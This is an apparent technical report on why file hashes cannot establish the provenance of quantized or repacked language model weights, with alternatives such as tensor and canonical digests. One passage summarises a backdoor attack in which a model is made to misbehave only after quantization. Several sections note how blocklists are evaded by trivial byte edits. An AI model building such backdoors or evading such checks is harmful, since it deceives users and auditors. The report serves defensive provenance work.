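# Why file hashes fail as provenance evidence for quantized or repacked model weights, and what can replace them

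## What a file hash proves about a model file

A file hash is a short value that a program computes from every byte of a file. Two files with the same hash are, for all practical purposes, identical, so engineers use hashes to check downloads and to keep lists of good and bad files. Hashes work poorly for establishing where an AI model came from, because most people who run openly released models on their own machines run converted copies, and a converted copy has a different hash from the original even though its weights come from the original.

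A language model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training, stored in arrays called tensors. It also holds metadata such as the model's name and the vocabulary used to split text. Developers usually release a full-precision source, with 16 or 32 bits per weight. A quantized copy approximates those weights in fewer bits, usually as small integer codes plus scale factors that groups of weights share. Quantization can shrink a model with seven billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to about 4, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop.

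Someone other than the developer usually makes that copy. The developer uploads the full-precision source to a sharing platform, most often Hugging Face. A quantizer (a person or group that makes and publishes quantized files) downloads it, converts it to GGUF, the single-file format of the open-source program llama.cpp, and uploads several sizes under its own account. The user then picks one, often inside an application such as Ollama. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that the 198 with usable model files came from 61 publishers.

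Quantizers now account for many model downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) traced 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads and found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent ones. In its sample of the most-downloaded models, the quantized share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. The share is probably much higher among people who run language models at home, because the sample also includes image, audio and classification models. Hugging Face (2026) says these intermediaries steer a meaningful part of what typical users can run.

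Records of which file came from which are incomplete. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators whose tasks included tracing derivations, because the platform's metadata often lacks them. *Learning From the Best* (2026), an analysis of popular models, had no standard flag even for whether a model is quantized, so it searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". A hash is appealing here because anyone can compute it from the file alone, without trusting a label.

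### From file to hash

SHA-256, the usual hash function for model files, accepts any input shorter than 2⁶⁴ bits (over two million terabytes) and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies the procedure. The program pads the file with a 1 bit, some zeros and the file's length, then cuts the result into 512-bit blocks, about 62 million for a 4-gigabyte model file. It starts with eight fixed 32-bit words. For each block in turn, it scrambles the words in 64 steps, mixing in data from the block, and adds the results to the values they had before that block. The eight words left after the last block are the hash.

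The scrambling explains why one changed bit gives an unrelated value. Each block supplies sixteen words, W₀ to W₁₅, and the program stretches them to 64, one per step, by the rule

W(t) = σ₁(W(t−2)) + W(t−7) + σ₀(W(t−15)) + W(t−16)

where σ₀ and σ₁ combine shifted and rotated copies of a word. A single altered bit changes one of the sixteen words, then several of the later ones, then most of them, and every step spreads the difference further across the eight running words. All later blocks start from the altered words. On average about half of the 256 output bits flip, which is also how far apart the hashes of two unrelated files lie. Hashes therefore have no near misses. Correcting a typo in the metadata and swapping in a completely different model have the same effect on the hash.

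Two properties of a hash function make a match trustworthy, and NIST's *Hash Functions* defines both. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find another input with the same hash as a given one. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. An outsider who wants to replace a developer's published file with a poisoned one of the same hash has to defeat second-preimage resistance, because the developer chose the original file. A dishonest quantizer chooses both files and so only has to find a collision, which is easier. The quantizer can prepare a harmless file and a harmful file with the same hash, wait for a reviewer to approve the harmless one, and then serve the harmful one.

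For SHA-256 neither attack is realistic. NIST rates its collision resistance at 128 bits, meaning it would take roughly 2¹²⁸ hash computations to find a collision. Its second-preimage strength is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks in the file, or about 230 bits for a 4-gigabyte file. Cryptanalysts test the function by attacking shortened versions of it. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) lists collisions for up to 31 of the 64 steps. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) constructs inputs that produce a prescribed hash, but only for 19 and 20 steps. Theoretical methods reach 24 to 47 steps but need at least 2²⁴⁰ computations. Researchers have produced full collisions for the older SHA-1, so a list of SHA-1 hashes offers little protection against someone who makes both files.

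In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays an NBC News report that the findings concern two elliptic curves, P-256 and Curve25519. If that is right, the findings threaten digital signatures that rely on those curves, including signatures over file hashes, but not SHA-256 itself.

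### What a match establishes

To check a file, the user computes its hash and compares it with a reference value. If the same web page supplies both the file and the reference value, anyone who can replace the file can also replace the hash, so a match shows only that the download arrived intact. A reference value from a separate channel, such as the developer's own site or a log written before an incident, is stronger evidence. When it launched a software library for signing models, Google pointed out that a model often passes between several teams or companies through model hubs, and that someone could tamper with it at each handover. A signature helps because it ties the reference value to whoever holds the signing key.

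A more basic problem with quantized files is that the developer's signature or published hash covers the full-precision source, as Liu and Tsai stress, and the user has a different file. Often the only reference hash for that file comes from whoever quantized it, and it is only as trustworthy as they are.

If the reference value is sound and the hashes match, the two files hold the same bytes, including all weights and metadata. The match does not establish who made the file, what they made it from, or whether it is safe to run, since an exact copy of a poisoned model is also poisoned.

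A matching hash also does not show that the file works. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 downloadable builds from Ollama's official library on programming tasks, and seven failed almost completely. Patodiya downloaded five of the seven again two months later and got byte-identical files, so a hash check would have passed all five. None of them solved any of the 164 tasks in the full benchmark. Patodiya also rebuilt them from the original weights and got the same tensors, so the files were not corrupt. The fault was in how the quantizer made them or in how poorly those models tolerate quantization.

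A file hash does not show descent, meaning whether one model's weights were made from another's. Several groups need to know this, especially when somebody has changed the file. A licensor wants to know whether a competitor's product runs on its model, since licence terms may also apply to modified copies. A buyer wants to check a vendor's statement about which model a system uses. When someone finds a backdoor in a widely used model, incident responders have to locate the copies in service, many of which will be quantized. Regulators with rules for a particular model need to recognise it on a server under another name.

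### Likelihood ratios

How much a hash comparison contributes to a question of descent can be put in numbers. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | descent) / P(evidence | no descent)

A ratio far above 1 favours descent, a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence against descent. The table gives the probabilities when an investigator compares a file's hash with that of a developer's full-precision source.

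| What the file is | Probability of a match | Probability of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the source | 1 | 0 |
| Quantized descendant of the source | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| Unrelated model | almost 0 | almost 1 |

An exact copy always matches, while an unrelated file matches by accident with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. In theory, a match is therefore about 10⁷⁷ times as likely for an exact copy as for an unrelated file. Human error makes the ratio much lower. If one comparison in ten thousand gives a false match because somebody hashed the wrong file or copied the wrong line, the ratio is closer to ten thousand, which would still be enough to settle most disputes.

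A hash match does not prove that one uploader copied from another. Liu and Tsai got the same bytes every time they ran the same quantization program on the same machine, so two people with identical set-ups could produce identical files independently. This hardly matters for tracing descent, since both files would come from the same source weights.

A hash mismatch is almost no evidence about whether a quantized file descends from a particular model. Quantization changes the bytes and usually shrinks the file to a fraction of its original size, so a mismatch is practically certain whether the file descends from that model or from an unrelated one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1. An investigator who thought there was a 30% chance that a GGUF file descended from a certain model should still think so after seeing the hashes differ.

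If "descent" includes exact copies as well as modified ones, a hash mismatch carries some information because it rules out exact copies. If h is the probability that a true descendant would match, the likelihood ratio for a mismatch is about 1 − h. For a file of unknown format, perhaps half of all descendants in circulation are untouched copies, so the ratio would be 0.5 and a mismatch would halve the odds of descent. But an investigator who already knows that the file is a 4-bit GGUF also knows that it cannot be a byte-for-byte copy of a 16-bit source, so h is zero and a mismatch leaves the odds essentially unchanged.

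### Hash lists and their blind spot

A registry could hold the hashes of a model's known quantized versions alongside that of the source, and a blocklist could do the same for files that nobody should run. A failed search of such a list is strong evidence only when the list is nearly complete. Here h is the list's coverage, meaning the chance that a true descendant of the kind under examination is on it. If the investigator from the earlier example searches a list that covers 40% of the quantized descendants and finds nothing, the ratio is 0.6 and the estimate drops from 30% to about 20%. With 99% coverage, it would drop below half a percent.

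A near-complete list of hashes is hard to build because people keep making new quantized versions. The repository Liu and Tsai used, from one quantizer for one small model (Qwen3.5-0.8B), offers 23 quantization types, each with its own hash. Other quantizers publish their own versions of popular models, and private users make more that they never submit to a registry. Computing the hashes in advance wouldn't solve this, because honest runs of the same quantization on different computers can produce different bytes.

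A small example in Patodiya's survey shows that a hash blocklist can fail even when no one is trying to evade it. One of the five broken Ollama files is a 2-bit version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The same model is also on Hugging Face in three uploads under unrelated names. Two are byte-identical to the Ollama file, so a blocklist with that file's hash would catch them, while a search by name would not. The third has exactly the same tensors and is just as broken, but the blocklist would miss it because the file has a different hash.

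Deliberate evasion takes almost no effort, because changing one character of metadata gives the file a new hash and leaves every weight intact. Coverage measured on ordinary downloads is therefore a poor guide to the files that matter most to a licensor or an incident responder, since h may be high for users who leave the file unchanged but close to zero for anyone with a reason to hide.

A hash's sensitivity to any change is useful for an allowlist, where an organisation runs only files whose hashes it has approved. Any modified file fails the check. But harmless conversions fail too, and whoever reviews a rejected file still does not know whether it descends from an approved model.

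## How repacking changes a file, and what file and tensor identifiers recover

Repacking means changing a model file's format, order, names, splitting or metadata without meaning to change what the model computes. People do it, for example, to stay under an upload limit or to use a program that reads a different format. The weights keep the same values, so someone who hashes the weights instead of the file can often recognise the copy.

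### Changing the bytes and keeping the numbers

ggml's *gguf.md* is the specification of the GGUF format (ggml is the library underneath llama.cpp). A GGUF file starts with a header that holds the metadata. Then comes a directory with one entry per tensor, giving its name, dimensions, number type and the position where its data starts. The tensor data follows and takes up nearly all of the file.

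The smallest change is an edit to the header, such as a corrected model name. Some header changes are unintentional. Liu and Tsai found that llama-quantize, llama.cpp's quantization program, writes the local path of the importance matrix (a file of statistics used to decide which weights to round most carefully) into the header. Two people who quantize the same model in the same way will therefore get different file hashes if their folders have different names. They also converted one model with an older and a newer release of llama.cpp's converter, and the two files had identical tensor data but different metadata.

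Tensor names and their order in the file are conventions. Developers often name the first layer's query matrix `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight`, while the GGUF convention is `blk.0.attn_q.weight`. Because each directory entry gives the position of its data, a program can load the tensors whatever their order in the file. Large models often come as several files, or shards, numbered like `00003-of-00009`. Joining the shards produces a new file whose hash matches none of theirs.

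Most developers publish weights on Hugging Face in the safetensors format, and converting them to GGUF makes several of these changes at once. The converter writes a new header, renames the tensors, lists their dimensions in the opposite order and adds the vocabulary, which developers publish in a separate file.

For some models the converter also moves numbers around inside a tensor. The attention layers of a LLaMA-type model mark a word's position by rotating pairs of values, and programs differ in which values they pair. Meta's original code pairs neighbours, so that value 0 goes with value 1. Hugging Face's version pairs each value in the first half of an attention head with its counterpart in the second half. The rows of the query and key matrices have to be in an order that suits the program. The GGUF specification includes the function that rearranges them. It cuts each head's rows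 into two halves and interleaves them, so a head with eight rows goes from

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

to

0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7.

The model computes the same attention scores because queries and keys are reordered in the same way and the program pairs them to match the new order. But six of the eight rows have changed position, so even a hash of that single tensor changes.

### Converting between number formats

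Converters often change the number type too, and whether this loses anything depends on the formats. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent e and a fraction f, and its value is normally

± 1.f × 2ᵉ

where the digits of f are binary. The three usual formats for full-precision weights divide their bits differently.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Smallest normal value | Largest value |
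|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 8 | 23 | 2⁻¹²⁶ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻¹²⁶ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 65,504 |

Converting bfloat16 to 32-bit floating point is lossless. The exponent fields are the same size, so the converter copies the 16 bits and appends 16 zeros. Dropping the zeros recovers the original numbers.

Converting bfloat16 to float16 is exact within float16's normal range, because float16 has ten fraction bits and bfloat16 has only seven. The largest bfloat16 value that fits in float16 is 65,280, and the next one, 65,536, overflows to infinity. Below 2⁻¹⁴, float16 can only represent multiples of 2⁻²⁴. All bfloat16 values down to 2⁻¹⁷ are such multiples, but many smaller ones are not, so the converter rounds them. Anything at or below 2⁻²⁵ becomes zero.

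Overflow is unlikely in practice because weights are rarely large, but very small weights are common enough to matter for a hash. If a model had seven billion weights that followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 1.4 million of them would change value in the conversion to float16, including some 8,000 that would become zero. These changes are too small to have much effect on the model's answers, but they mean that a float16 copy of a bfloat16 model is usually not an exact repacking, even though both formats use 16 bits per weight.

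### What existing identifiers cover

Hugging Face keeps a small pointer file in place of each large file. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer includes the large file's size and the SHA-256 of its contents, which is the ordinary file hash.

A repository revision on the same platform covers more than the weights. It is a hash from the version-control system git that depends on every file in the repository, the author, the date, the message and the previous revision. Correcting a typo in the description creates a new revision with the same weights, and uploading the same files to another account creates an unrelated one. A revision is still a good record of exactly which release somebody started from, and Liu and Tsai give one for the source they converted.

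Hugging Face's storage system also computes hashes of small pieces of each file, and many of these survive repacking. Denis (2026), in *XET*, specifies the procedure. A program reads the file one byte at a time and updates a 64-bit number h by the rule

h ← 2h + T(b) mod 2⁶⁴

where T(b) is an entry for the byte b in a fixed table. Whenever the top 16 bits of h are all zero, the program ends the current chunk, as long as the chunk has reached 8 KiB. If no such point turns up, it ends the chunk at 128 KiB. Each doubling shifts older bytes to the left, and after 64 steps a byte has no influence on h. Chunk boundaries therefore depend mainly on nearby content, and an insertion at the start of a file disturbs only a few chunks before the boundaries fall back into their old places. The program hashes each chunk and then combines the chunk hashes into a hash for the whole file.

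According to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, a 20-gigabyte file has 312,500 chunks. Editing the file's metadata, reordering its large tensors or splitting it into shards would change the combined hash but leave almost all the chunk hashes intact. Converting from safetensors to GGUF also preserves most chunks if the number type stays the same, except those in the rearranged attention tensors.

Hugging Face splits files into chunks to avoid storing the same data twice, but an investigator can split two files the same way and count the chunks they share. Unrelated models should share almost none, except perhaps a few from a common vocabulary, so a large overlap is strong evidence that the weights have a common source. The method fails if someone changes the number type, because that alters bytes throughout the file.

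Docker, a company whose tools package software into containers, distributes models through the same registries as containers. Each model has a manifest, a short text file that lists the SHA-256 digest, or hash, of every component. Docker stores the GGUF file as one component, raw and uncompressed, so an investigator can compare its digest directly with a SHA-256 from Hugging Face. Docker uses the digest of the manifest as the model's ID, so the ID also depends on the licence text and on a configuration file that contains the creation time. If somebody packages the same GGUF file on two different days, the model IDs will differ, and an investigator has to compare the GGUF digests to see that the weights are the same.

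llama.cpp comes with a tool, gguf-hash, that ignores metadata altogether. According to its documentation, *llama-gguf-hash*, its purpose is to check tensor data even after someone has updated the metadata. As the source code in llama.cpp's *gguf-hash.cpp* shows, the tool hashes the raw bytes of each tensor separately and also runs all of them, in file order, through a single hash for the whole model. It would have matched the broken Phi-3.5-mini upload that a file-hash blocklist misses in Patodiya's survey.

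Reordering the tensors changes the whole-model hash but not the hashes of individual tensors. Renaming a tensor changes neither, because the tool doesn't hash names or shapes. This helps with recognising copies, but it also means that swapping the names of two tensors of the same size leaves the whole-model hash unchanged, even though the model will probably stop working.

The tool's default hash function, XXH64, detects accidental damage but does not protect against deliberate collisions, so an investigator should select SHA-256. When the tool checks a model against a saved list, it looks up each entry by file name and tensor name, so renaming the file is enough to produce "Not Found" for every tensor. An investigator could easily mistake this result for evidence that the model is different.

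Other developers have dealt with some of these gaps. KerfuffleV2's *GGUF Tools* offers a checksum that sorts a file's fields before hashing, so their order doesn't affect the result. Ollama's *manifest* (2025) describes a format that lists each tensor's digest, name, number type and shape. It doesn't specify how to spell number types, so two programs could produce different manifests for the same tensor if one writes "F32" and the other "float32".

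### A canonical tensor digest

To get a more robust identifier, one could apply fixed rules to everything that repacking can vary, then hash the result. One possible procedure has five steps.

1. Collect the tensors from all shards and ignore the rest of the files.
2. Translate the tensor names into one convention, list the dimensions in one order, and undo any known rearrangement of attention rows.
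3. Write every value as a 32-bit float with its bytes in a fixed order. Both bfloat16 and float16 convert to this format exactly, so nothing is lost.
4. Hash each tensor together with its name and shape.
5. Sort the tensors by name and combine their hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash is computed from the hashes below it.

With four tensors, the calculation looks like this, where ‖ means joining two strings of bytes:

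Lᵢ = SHA-256(0 ‖ nameᵢ ‖ shapeᵢ ‖ valuesᵢ) for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

N₁₂ = SHA-256(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)

N₃₄ = SHA-256(1 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)

root = SHA-256(1 ‖ N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)

The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a combined hash as the hash of a tensor. In practice, the program must also record the length of each name and shape to mark where one ends and the next begins.

The root is a single 256-bit value that identifies all the weights. A plain list of tensor hashes would be enough to compare two models, but a tree also lets someone prove that one tensor belongs to a model without revealing the others. To check tensor 3 in the example, a verifier needs only the tensor, L₄, N₁₂ and the published root. Liu and Tsai count 339 tensors in Qwen2.5-7B, so a proof for that model would need at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes. A company that keeps its weights secret could publish the root when it finishes a model,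 and later show a court or an auditor a single tensor.

The table compares the root with two of the existing identifiers.

| Change | SHA-256 of the file | gguf-hash for the whole model | Canonical root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing metadata | changes | same | same |
| Renaming tensors | changes | same | same, if the rules cover the new names |
| Reordering tensors | changes | changes | same |
| Splitting into shards | changes | changes | same |
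| Rearranging attention rows | changes | changes | same, if the rules cover the rearrangement |
| bfloat16 to 32-bit | changes | changes | same |
| bfloat16 to float16 | changes | changes | same only if every value fits |
| Quantizing to 4 bits | changes | changes | changes |

The rules need to cover some awkward cases. Some models use the same matrix for reading and producing words, and a file may store it once or twice. Zero can also have more than one encoding. In Liu and Tsai's trials, two types of processor wrote different bytes for blocks of an 8-bit tensor that contained only zeros. Raw hashes of that tensor differ, but canonical digests would match if they were computed from the decoded numbers, with negative zero treated as zero. If a converter does arithmetic on a tensor, such as adding a constant to every value, the rules must include a way to reverse it exactly.

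### Why it fails at the first rounded value

Suppose one weight is 2⁻³⁰ in the bfloat16 source. Step 3 converts it to the four bytes `30 80 00 00` in hexadecimal. In a float16 copy, the weight rounds to zero, so the same step gives `00 00 00 00`. The tensor's hash is then unrelated to the original, as is every hash above it, including the root.

If only one of 339 tensors has changed, comparing the individual tensor hashes will reveal this, and the 338 matches would be overwhelming evidence of shared weights. But the 1.4 million changes in the float16 example would be spread over all the large tensors, so hardly any of those would match. Because float16 conversion uses a standard rounding rule, a developer can do the conversion and publish a second root for the result. Quantization to 4 bits has many variants and rounds nearly every weight, so the only tensors that can still match are those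 the quantizer leaves at full precision, as it does with some tensors in the Qwen3.5 files that Liu and Tsai examined.

It might seem that a more tolerant digest could get around this by rounding all weights to a coarse grid before hashing them, so that small differences vanish. The trouble is that some weights always lie close to the border between two grid points, and a tiny change pushes them across. Suppose the chance of this is only one in a million for each weight. A tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, and the probability that none of them crosses a border is

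(1 − 10⁻⁶)^16,800,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁶·⁸ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 20 million. An exact hash needs every single value to agree, so recognising a quantized model from its weights takes a measure of similarity instead.

A canonical digest is also easy to evade on purpose. A short script could change the last bit of one weight in each tensor, which would change every hash with no noticeable effect on the model. This takes slightly more effort than editing a line of metadata. The digest is therefore mainly useful for finding copies that people repacked in good faith.

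### Identifiers that people assign

The identifiers so far are all computed from the file. A person can also assign a model an identifier, such as a serial number in a registry or a UUID, a 128-bit label that software usually generates at random. An assigned identifier doesn't depend on the weights, so it can survive quantization, but only if someone copies it into the new file.

GGUF has optional fields for recording a model's provenance. They include a UUID for the model, a UUID and web address for the source it was converted from, and the name, author, version and organisation of each "base model". According to ggml's specification, the source fields are meant to help people track provenance and find the original after someone modifies a model. All these fields are ordinary text. *9 Metadata Override*, a page of llama.cpp documentation, shows how a user can fill them in from a file at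 conversion. Its example lists GPT-3 as a parent model, and nothing in the format prevents someone from making the same claim about a real file.

The gguf-hash tool can also compute a UUID from the tensor data. It hashes a fixed prefix and all the tensors with SHA-1, keeps 128 bits of the result, and overwrites six of them to mark the UUID type. Anyone with the file can recompute and check this UUID, which is impossible with a random one. But it changes when the weights do, so a quantized file can only carry its source's UUID as a copied label. Because only 122 bits are free, creating two models with the same UUID would take roughly 2⁶¹ attempts. A well-funded attacker could do that, so the UUID is better suited to cataloguing models than to security checks.

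Even a "base model" entry made in good faith can be ambiguous. For a quantized copy of a fine-tuned model, it could mean the full-precision fine-tuned model or the model it was fine-tuned from. Liu and Tsai encountered this ambiguity when they used declared base models to look for the source weights of popular GGUF files. They treat their count as an upper bound because the declared base model is sometimes the one that was fine-tuned, not the fine-tuned result.

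An assigned identifier's value as evidence depends on how often people copy it and how often they make it up. Suppose that 60% of a model's quantized descendants name it as their base model, and that 1% of unrelated files do so falsely. Finding the name then has a likelihood ratio of 60, which would raise a 30% probability of descent to about 96%. Not finding it has a ratio of about 0.4, which would lower the same 30% to about 15%. Both results would be useful for sorting ordinary uploads.

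In a dispute the rates are very different. A company that wants to hide its use of a licensed model will delete the field, and a seller who wants a mediocre model to look impressive may add a famous name, so neither the field's absence nor its presence means much. The field is most convincing when the uploader had a reason to leave it out, for instance if they are selling the model and the base model's licence forbids commercial use.

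## How quantization changes the stored numbers

Repacking leaves the weights unchanged or nearly unchanged, but quantization rounds nearly all of them. It divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as an integer code, with one scale shared across the block. The scale sets the spacing between the values a weight can round to, and a program decodes each weight by multiplying its code by the scale.

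### A worked block

Suppose a block holds these eight weights:

0.12, −0.50, 0.33, 0.07, −0.21, 0.44, −0.02, 0.70

A 4-bit code can take 16 values. A simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and picks the scale so that the weight furthest from zero maps to 7 or −7. Here that weight is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The program divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number.

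| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Code | Decoded value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.50 | −5.0 | −5 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| −0.21 | −2.1 | −2 | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| 0.44 | 4.4 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.02 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |

The block took up 16 bytes at 16 bits per weight. The eight codes fit into 4 bytes and a 16-bit scale adds 2, so the quantized block takes up 6 bytes.

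If the first weight had been 0.10 instead of 0.12, the scale would still be 0.1 and the code would still be 1, so the six bytes would be identical. Any first weight between 0.05 and 0.15 gives the same result, and bfloat16 has about 200 values in that range. Quantization reduces the whole block from 128 bits to 48, so on average 2⁸⁰ possible inputs share each possible output. Nobody can recover the original weights from the quantized block, so a quantized file isn't enough to compute the source's hash.

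Someone who has a candidate source can quantize it and compare the result with the file. A match shows that the candidate could have produced the file, but other sources could have produced it too. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) describes an attack that exploits this ambiguity. The attacker trains a model to misbehave, then retrains it to behave well while keeping its weights within ranges that will probably leave the quantized version unchanged. The retraining freezes the weights that determine the scales and lets the rest, about 75 to 82% of the total, move between their original and decoded values. The two full-precision models behave differently but become almost the same model after quantization. This is less of a problem for establishing descent, because an independently trained model has no realistic chance of producing the same codes across billions of weights.

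The rounding also depends on the choice of scale. If a program uses 0.097 instead of 0.1, then 0.44 / 0.097 is 4.54, and the code for that weight changes from 4 to 5. The other seven codes stay the same. This version is a little less accurate, with squared errors that add up to 0.0061 instead of 0.0043, but accuracy doesn't single out one correct answer either. llama.cpp's Q4_0 format allows codes from −8 to 7 and divides the weight furthest from zero by −8. For these eight weights that rule gives a scale of −0.0875 and the codes

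−1, 6, −4, −1, 2, −5, 0, −8

with a total squared error of 0.0040. It is about as faithful to the source as the first version, and the only code the two have in common is the zero.

### Q8_0 and Q4_K

Q8_0, the simplest widely used GGUF format, stores weights in blocks of 32. Each block has a scale equal to its largest absolute weight divided by 127. Each weight's code takes one byte and the scale takes two, so a block takes 34 bytes, or 8.5 bits per weight, according to C-Kernel-Engine's *Quantization Formats Visual Guide*. Because a fixed formula determines the scale, separately written programs can produce the same file. The documentation of *rlx gguf*, a library for writing GGUF files, reports that the library's Q8_0 output is byte-identical to llama.cpp's.

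Q4_K is more elaborate. It is one of the "k-quants", a family of formats with 256 weights per block. Modular's *block_Q4_K* lists the fields:

- a 16-bit scale for the whole block (2 bytes)
- a 16-bit offset for the whole block (2 bytes)
- a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset for each of eight groups of 32 weights (12 bytes)
- 256 codes of 4 bits each (128 bytes)

That makes 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. A program decodes a weight in group j as

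weight ≈ d · sⱼ · q − m · oⱼ

where d and m are the block's scale and offset, sⱼ and oⱼ are the group's 6-bit numbers, and q is the code, from 0 to 15.

Quantization formats group weights because one unusually large weight stretches the scale and makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares it. *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, a 2026 comparison of llama.cpp's formats, gives this as the reason smaller blocks often improve quality at the same nominal number of bits. But scales take up space. If every group of 32 weights had its own 16-bit scale and offset, as in the older Q4_1 format, the file would use 5 bits per weight. Q4_K quantizes the scales as well, which reduces this to 4.5 bits and shrinks a file of seven billion weights from 4.4 gigabytes to 3.9.

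File names often contain a label such as Q4_K_M, which describes a mixture of formats. Egashira and colleagues explain that the suffixes S, M and L indicate how many layers get more bits than the label's number suggests. The label therefore doesn't specify which format each tensor uses.

### The scale search

In Q4_K, the program searches for good scales instead of calculating them from the largest weight. The procedure apparently existed only as source code until Egashira and colleagues wrote it out. For each group of 32 weights, the procedure is roughly as follows.

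1. Start with a scale and an offset that spread the 16 codes evenly over the group's range.
2. Change the scale slightly and round all the weights to codes.
3. Find the scale and offset that fit those codes best.
4. Keep the new values if they have a smaller error than the best so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining candidates. The current code tries 21 of them, or 37 if it has an importance matrix.

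The program then rounds the eight scales and offsets to 6 bits and computes the final codes from the rounded values.

Step 3 is a weighted linear regression. It minimises

Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − s·qᵢ − b)²

where xᵢ is a weight, qᵢ its code, pᵢ its importance, s the scale and b the offset. If there is no offset and all weights are equally important, the best scale is

s = Σ xᵢqᵢ / Σ qᵢ²

For the worked block with its original codes, that is 10.76 / 105, or about 0.1025. Using this scale instead of the obvious 0.1 reduces the total squared error from 0.0043 to 0.0037 without changing any of the codes.

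The search affects hashes because candidates often have almost the same error. A difference in the last digit of a calculation, for instance between two types of processor, can then decide which one is chosen. The format also doesn't prescribe a particular search. The k-quant encoder in *rlx gguf* uses a simpler search than llama.cpp's, and its files are valid but of slightly lower quality. Two people can therefore quantize the same source to the same format and get different bytes because they used different software.

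### The importance matrix

An importance matrix provides better values for pᵢ. llama.cpp has a tool that computes one from a model and a text dataset. The idea is that a rounding error matters more when the model multiplies it by a large number. A layer computes each output as a sum of weights times inputs, so if rounding changes weight j by rⱼ and the input is aⱼ, the output changes by Σ aⱼrⱼ. Squaring this and averaging over the sample text gives

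average of (Σ aⱼrⱼ)² = Σ (average of aⱼ²) · rⱼ² + cross terms

The cross terms are small if the inputs are not strongly correlated. Without them, a weight's importance is the average square of its input, which is easy to record while the model runs. llama.cpp then combines this average with the weight's magnitude.

If the sample text makes the weight 0.44 in the worked block ten times as important as the others, the best scale for the same codes rises from 0.1025 to 0.1068. The error on 0.44 shrinks from 0.030 to 0.013, while the error on 0.70 grows from 0.017 to 0.048. Different sample text would give different importances, and so a different scale.

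Even very small differences in the importance matrix can change the quantized file. Liu and Tsai requantized a model with a matrix whose values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%. With everything else the same, 141 of the 335 tensors changed.

### GPTQ, AWQ and 4-bit floating point

Other quantization methods are common outside GGUF. *GuidedQuant* (Kim, El Halabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies two dominant approaches. One minimises the error in each layer's output, and the other weights each rounding error by its estimated effect on the model's final loss. GPTQ and AWQ take the first approach in different ways.

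GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error. The adjustment depends on how the layer's inputs correlate in some sample text. Suppose the weights 0.33 and 0.44 from the worked block have inputs that are nearly always equal. Rounding 0.33 to 0.30 loses 0.03, so GPTQ adds about 0.03 to the other weight, which becomes 0.47 and gets the code 5 instead of 4. The two decoded weights add up to 0.80, which is closer to the original total of 0.77 than the 0.70 that ordinary rounding would give. Because of these adjustments, a GPTQ code is often not the nearest one to the original weight, and someone who tests for descent by rounding the source weights and comparing codes should expect many disagreements.

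AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) finds weights whose inputs tend to be large, multiplies them by a factor before rounding, and divides their inputs by the same factor. Without rounding, this would leave the layer's output unchanged. At a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.33 normally rounds to 0.3, an error of 0.03. If AWQ doubles it to 0.66, it rounds to 0.7, stored as code 7. With the inputs halved, this acts like a weight of 0.35, an error of 0.02. The worst possible error for that weight also halves, as long as doubling it doesn't increase the block's scale. AWQ tries a range of factors and keeps those with the smallest output error on sample text. It usually folds the division into the preceding layer, so it can change tensors that it never quantizes.

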